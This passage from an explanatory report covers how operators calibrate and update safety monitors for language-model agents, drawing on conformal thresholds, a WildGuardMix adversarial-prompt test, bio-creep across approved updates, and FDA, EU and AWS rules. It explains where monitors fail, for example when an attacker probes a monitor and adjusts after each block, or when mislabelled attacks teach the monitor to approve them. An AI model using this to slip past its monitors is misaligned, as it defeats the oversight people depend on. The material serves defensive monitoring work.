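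Actual performance is usually better than a worst-case bound. An operator can also query suspicious actions more often than ordinary ones, as long as the system records the probability of each query and corrects for it. Skalse and colleagues prove that varying the query rate can't improve the worst case, but say it may help when the cases follow a pattern. In simulations with 50,000 cases, *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023) found that a forecaster that chose when to request labels used far fewer of them and did only slightly worse than one that saw every label.

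### A test on safety prompts

Skalse and colleagues tested their method on WildGuardMix, a collection of ordinary prompts and adversarial prompts written to disguise harmful requests. They trained a small language model on 10,719 ordinary prompts to sort prompts into 14 categories, one safe and 13 for different risks. On separate test prompts, its accuracy was 79% for ordinary prompts and 59% for adversarial ones.

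The algorithm then processed 8,584 ordinary prompts and, in separate runs, 6,404 adversarial ones. It requested labels for about 4.9% of the ordinary prompts (roughly 420) and 5.4% of the adversarial ones (roughly 345). Coverage stayed above the guaranteed level in both cases. With β at 0.75 and 64 possible thresholds, coverage on the adversarial prompts was 72%, compared with the 48% the formula guarantees. A standard method given every label produced modestly smaller sets for the same coverage.

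These results are encouraging for tuning with few labels, but they don't show how well the method would approve or block. At that setting, the sets contained about three categories on average. If a set contains "safe" and two kinds of risk, the monitor needs a rule for whether to block. Coverage doesn't determine the false approval rate or the false block rate.

The prompts were also in random order, so each run had a steady mix of traffic. In a test on images, Skalse and colleagues switched from clean to damaged pictures partway through. Coverage got worse but recovered quickly. They didn't run an equivalent test on safety prompts, with ordinary traffic suddenly turning into an attack.

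The guarantee depends on two assumptions that may not hold for a monitor. The first is that every label is correct. If reviewers consistently mistake a new attack for normal behavior, the algorithm will learn to approve it. The second is that the cases are fixed in advance. The guarantee covers an attacker who knows the classifier and the algorithm in detail and plans the worst possible sequence, but not one who changes the sequence after seeing the system's decisions. Real attackers can do this by probing a monitor and adjusting each time it blocks them.

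Slow labels also weaken the guarantee. If labels can arrive up to d rounds late, Skalse and colleagues suggest running d copies of the algorithm in rotation, which multiplies the regret bound by the cube root of d. A monitor that handles 1,000 actions while a reviewer checks one would have a bound ten times as high.

### Calibrating before release

An operator can avoid these problems by choosing a threshold before release and leaving it alone. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, did this for phishing and spam filters using 2,000 emails known to be legitimate. For each new email, they calculated

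p = (1 + number of legitimate emails that score at least as high) / 2,001

They flagged the email if p was at most 1%, meaning no more than 19 of the 2,000 legitimate emails scored at least as high. As with DreamGuard's threshold, the limit on false alarms holds on average if future legitimate cases resemble the old ones.

They compared this with the usual method of choosing a threshold that meets the target on a validation set.

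| Scoring model | Usual method: caught | Usual method: false alarms | ConformalGuard: caught | ConformalGuard: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained for the task | 99.6% | 0.8% | 99.5% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.8% | 4.0% | 87.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 1.5% | 56.4% | 0.1% |

Meeting the guarantee on false alarms made GPT-4o miss almost half of the unwanted emails. Its scores took only ten different values, so no threshold gave a false alarm rate close to the 1% target. Averaging three runs at a setting that made its answers vary produced finer scores and raised the share caught to 73%, with 0.5% false alarms. These are older models, but any monitor that asks a language model for a round number could have the same problem.

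Bista and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 legitimate examples. With 100, the average false alarm rate for BERT was still 0.6%, but it varied so much between samples that some operators would have exceeded the target.

Like DreamGuard's method, this one doesn't limit missed attacks. A similar 1% limit on false approvals would require at least 99 representative unsafe actions, and it still might not hold for a new kind of attack.

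The limit on false alarms can also fail when legitimate traffic changes. When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on legitimate emails from one collection and tested it on another, the false alarm rate was 2.1%, about twice the target. They advise freezing the whole scoring system before calibration and recalibrating with fresh legitimate examples after any change to the model or prompt. A fixed threshold therefore still needs new labels from time to time, though fewer than continuous tuning does.

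### How a series of approved updates can make a system worse

Many operators will prefer to update a monitor occasionally and test each new version before using it. Even then, the monitor can get worse over successive updates if each test compares the new version only with the previous one. Medical researchers call the same problem in drug trials bio-creep. It happens when a new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the current one and then becomes the standard for the next trial.

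Suppose a monitor blocks 90% of unsafe actions and approves 90% of safe ones, and an update passes if it improves one rate and lowers the other by no more than 5 percentage points. The first update lowers the share of unsafe actions blocked to 87.5% and raises the share of safe actions approved to 91.25%, so it passes. The second also passes, because it raises the share of unsafe actions blocked by 1.25 points and lowers the share of safe actions approved by 2.5 points. Both rates have now fallen to 88.75%. If these two kinds of update keep alternating, both rates will be 77.5% after 20 updates in total.

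Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated this pattern and several others in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. The table shows sensitivity, the share of true cases that a medical device detects. The first two columns give the final value, and the last gives the average over the whole simulation.

| Approval policy | Updates slowly get worse | Updates alternate between better and worse | Updates quickly get better |
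|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Approve everything | No better than chance | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| Test against the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Test against the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Test against every approved version, with an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |

Testing against the last version allowed bio-creep in the first simulation. Testing against the first version prevented most of it, but worked poorly in the second simulation, where the original device was so weak that an update could make the current device much worse and still beat the original. Testing against every approved version did well in both simulations. It was slower to accept real improvements, as the last column shows, but still much better than never updating.

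The error budget is necessary because even a good test occasionally passes a bad update, and the chance of at least one such mistake grows with the number of tests. Feng and colleagues limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 within a moving window of 15 time points. With one new version at each point, this leaves roughly a 1% chance of wrongly approving each version. Part of the budget becomes available again as old tests leave the window. With a permanent budget, the policy would eventually be unable to approve any more updates.

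A second policy gains extra budget whenever a new version proves clearly better than the previous benchmark. Feng and colleagues also suggest that experts review the whole system every couple of years and that an automatic policy handle updates in between.

These tests take a lot of labels when unsafe actions are rare. Suppose an operator wants to rule out a 5-point drop in the share of unsafe actions blocked, with a 5% chance of passing an update that bad and an 80% chance of passing one that is as good as the current version. If the two versions disagree on 5% of unsafe actions, the test needs about 120 confirmed unsafe actions. If only 0.5% of traffic is unsafe, finding that many by random sampling would mean labelling about 24,000 actions. Planted test actions need much less labelling, but cover only attacks that somebody has thought of.

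### Approving updates when conditions change

The error budget works only if a version that is better now stays better. When Feng and colleagues simulated a ranking of versions that kept changing, the policy approved updates that looked good only temporarily. Its average sensitivity was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for never updating.

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) addresses this with a system that learns which approval policy to use. The system runs up to 12 policies, ranging from very cautious to very permissive, and gives more weight to those whose choices have recently worked well. It can also abstain from predicting, for a fixed penalty.

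Abstaining limits the damage from a bad policy. If conditions don't change too much between time points, the average loss is guaranteed not to exceed the loss from abstaining plus a chosen margin. In the simulations, that margin was 60% of the loss from abstaining, so the guarantee was fairly loose.

The version with 12 policies did about as well as the best single policy, or better, in all four simulations. It abstained more when conditions shifted than when they were stable. In a test on 11 years of Yelp reviews, the average error of a fixed model that predicted star ratings rose from 0.85 to 1.15 stars. Feng's system did almost as well as repeated testing, the best policy on those data.

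A monitor would abstain by sending the action to a person, so abstaining would work only if enough reviewers were available when conditions were changing fastest. The method also needs correct labels at every step, and a monitor's log of verdicts could not replace them. Feng used 75 new labelled cases at each of 50 time points in the simulations and 2,000 reviews a month in the Yelp test.

### US rules for medical devices

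The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally approved only "locked" algorithms, which stay the same after approval. According to Feng and colleagues, the agency proposed in 2019 to let manufacturers describe their planned changes and testing methods in advance, then make those changes without further review. The proposal didn't specify what the tests should be.

Congress put a version of this idea into law in December 2022, allowing manufacturers to ask the FDA to authorize a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The FDA's guidance recommends that the plan describe each type of change, how the manufacturer will develop and test it, and what risks it creates. A plan can include automatic updates, but they have to stay within its limits and pass its tests.

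These rules don't apply to most monitors for language-model agents, which are not medical devices, but they could apply to a hospital alarm that adjusts its own limits. An alarm that set them using only its past verdicts would probably not qualify, because the manufacturer would have no evidence that a new limit was still safe and effective. Capping the limit or resetting it regularly would reduce the risk but wouldn't provide that evidence. A plan that tested every new limit on labelled patient records would have a much better chance of qualifying.

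### The EU's rule on feedback loops

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act deals with this problem more directly for high-risk AI systems that keep learning after release. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs, and must take appropriate measures against any such feedback loops.

This requirement doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but National Law Review reports that an amendment to the Act came into force on July 27, 2026 and postponed many of the obligations for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date is December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does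 it become enforceable now* (2026) notes that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish technical standards. Companies that follow those standards will be presumed to comply with the corresponding obligations.

A monitor for a programming agent would usually fall outside the high-risk category, but one in a hiring or credit system might fall within it. Article 15(4) doesn't explicitly require outside labels, so a company could argue that caps, resets and slow updates are appropriate measures. But a verdict-only monitor has the kind of feedback loop that the article describes, and there are practical ways to reduce it further, such as labelling a random sample. The company would therefore have difficulty arguing that it had reduced the risk as far as possible. Until standards or court decisions clarify the wording, nobody can be certain how regulators will apply it.

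### Amazon's advice to developers

Developers outside these regulated areas have only voluntary guidance. *AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles*, from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, recommends improving AI agents by collecting feedback on every interaction, testing prompt and configuration changes offline, and then releasing them gradually. It advises against letting agents modify themselves while they run, because noisy feedback can make them worse and a bad automatic update can affect every copy at once.

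A monitor that resets its threshold from its own verdicts during use would clearly go against this advice. An outer loop could follow it by only proposing new thresholds, which engineers would test before release. AWS recommends comparing an agent's behavior with examples of correct behavior, but also allows a language model to judge the results. A judge that makes the same mistakes as the monitor could pass a bad threshold, so at least some of the test cases need outside labels.
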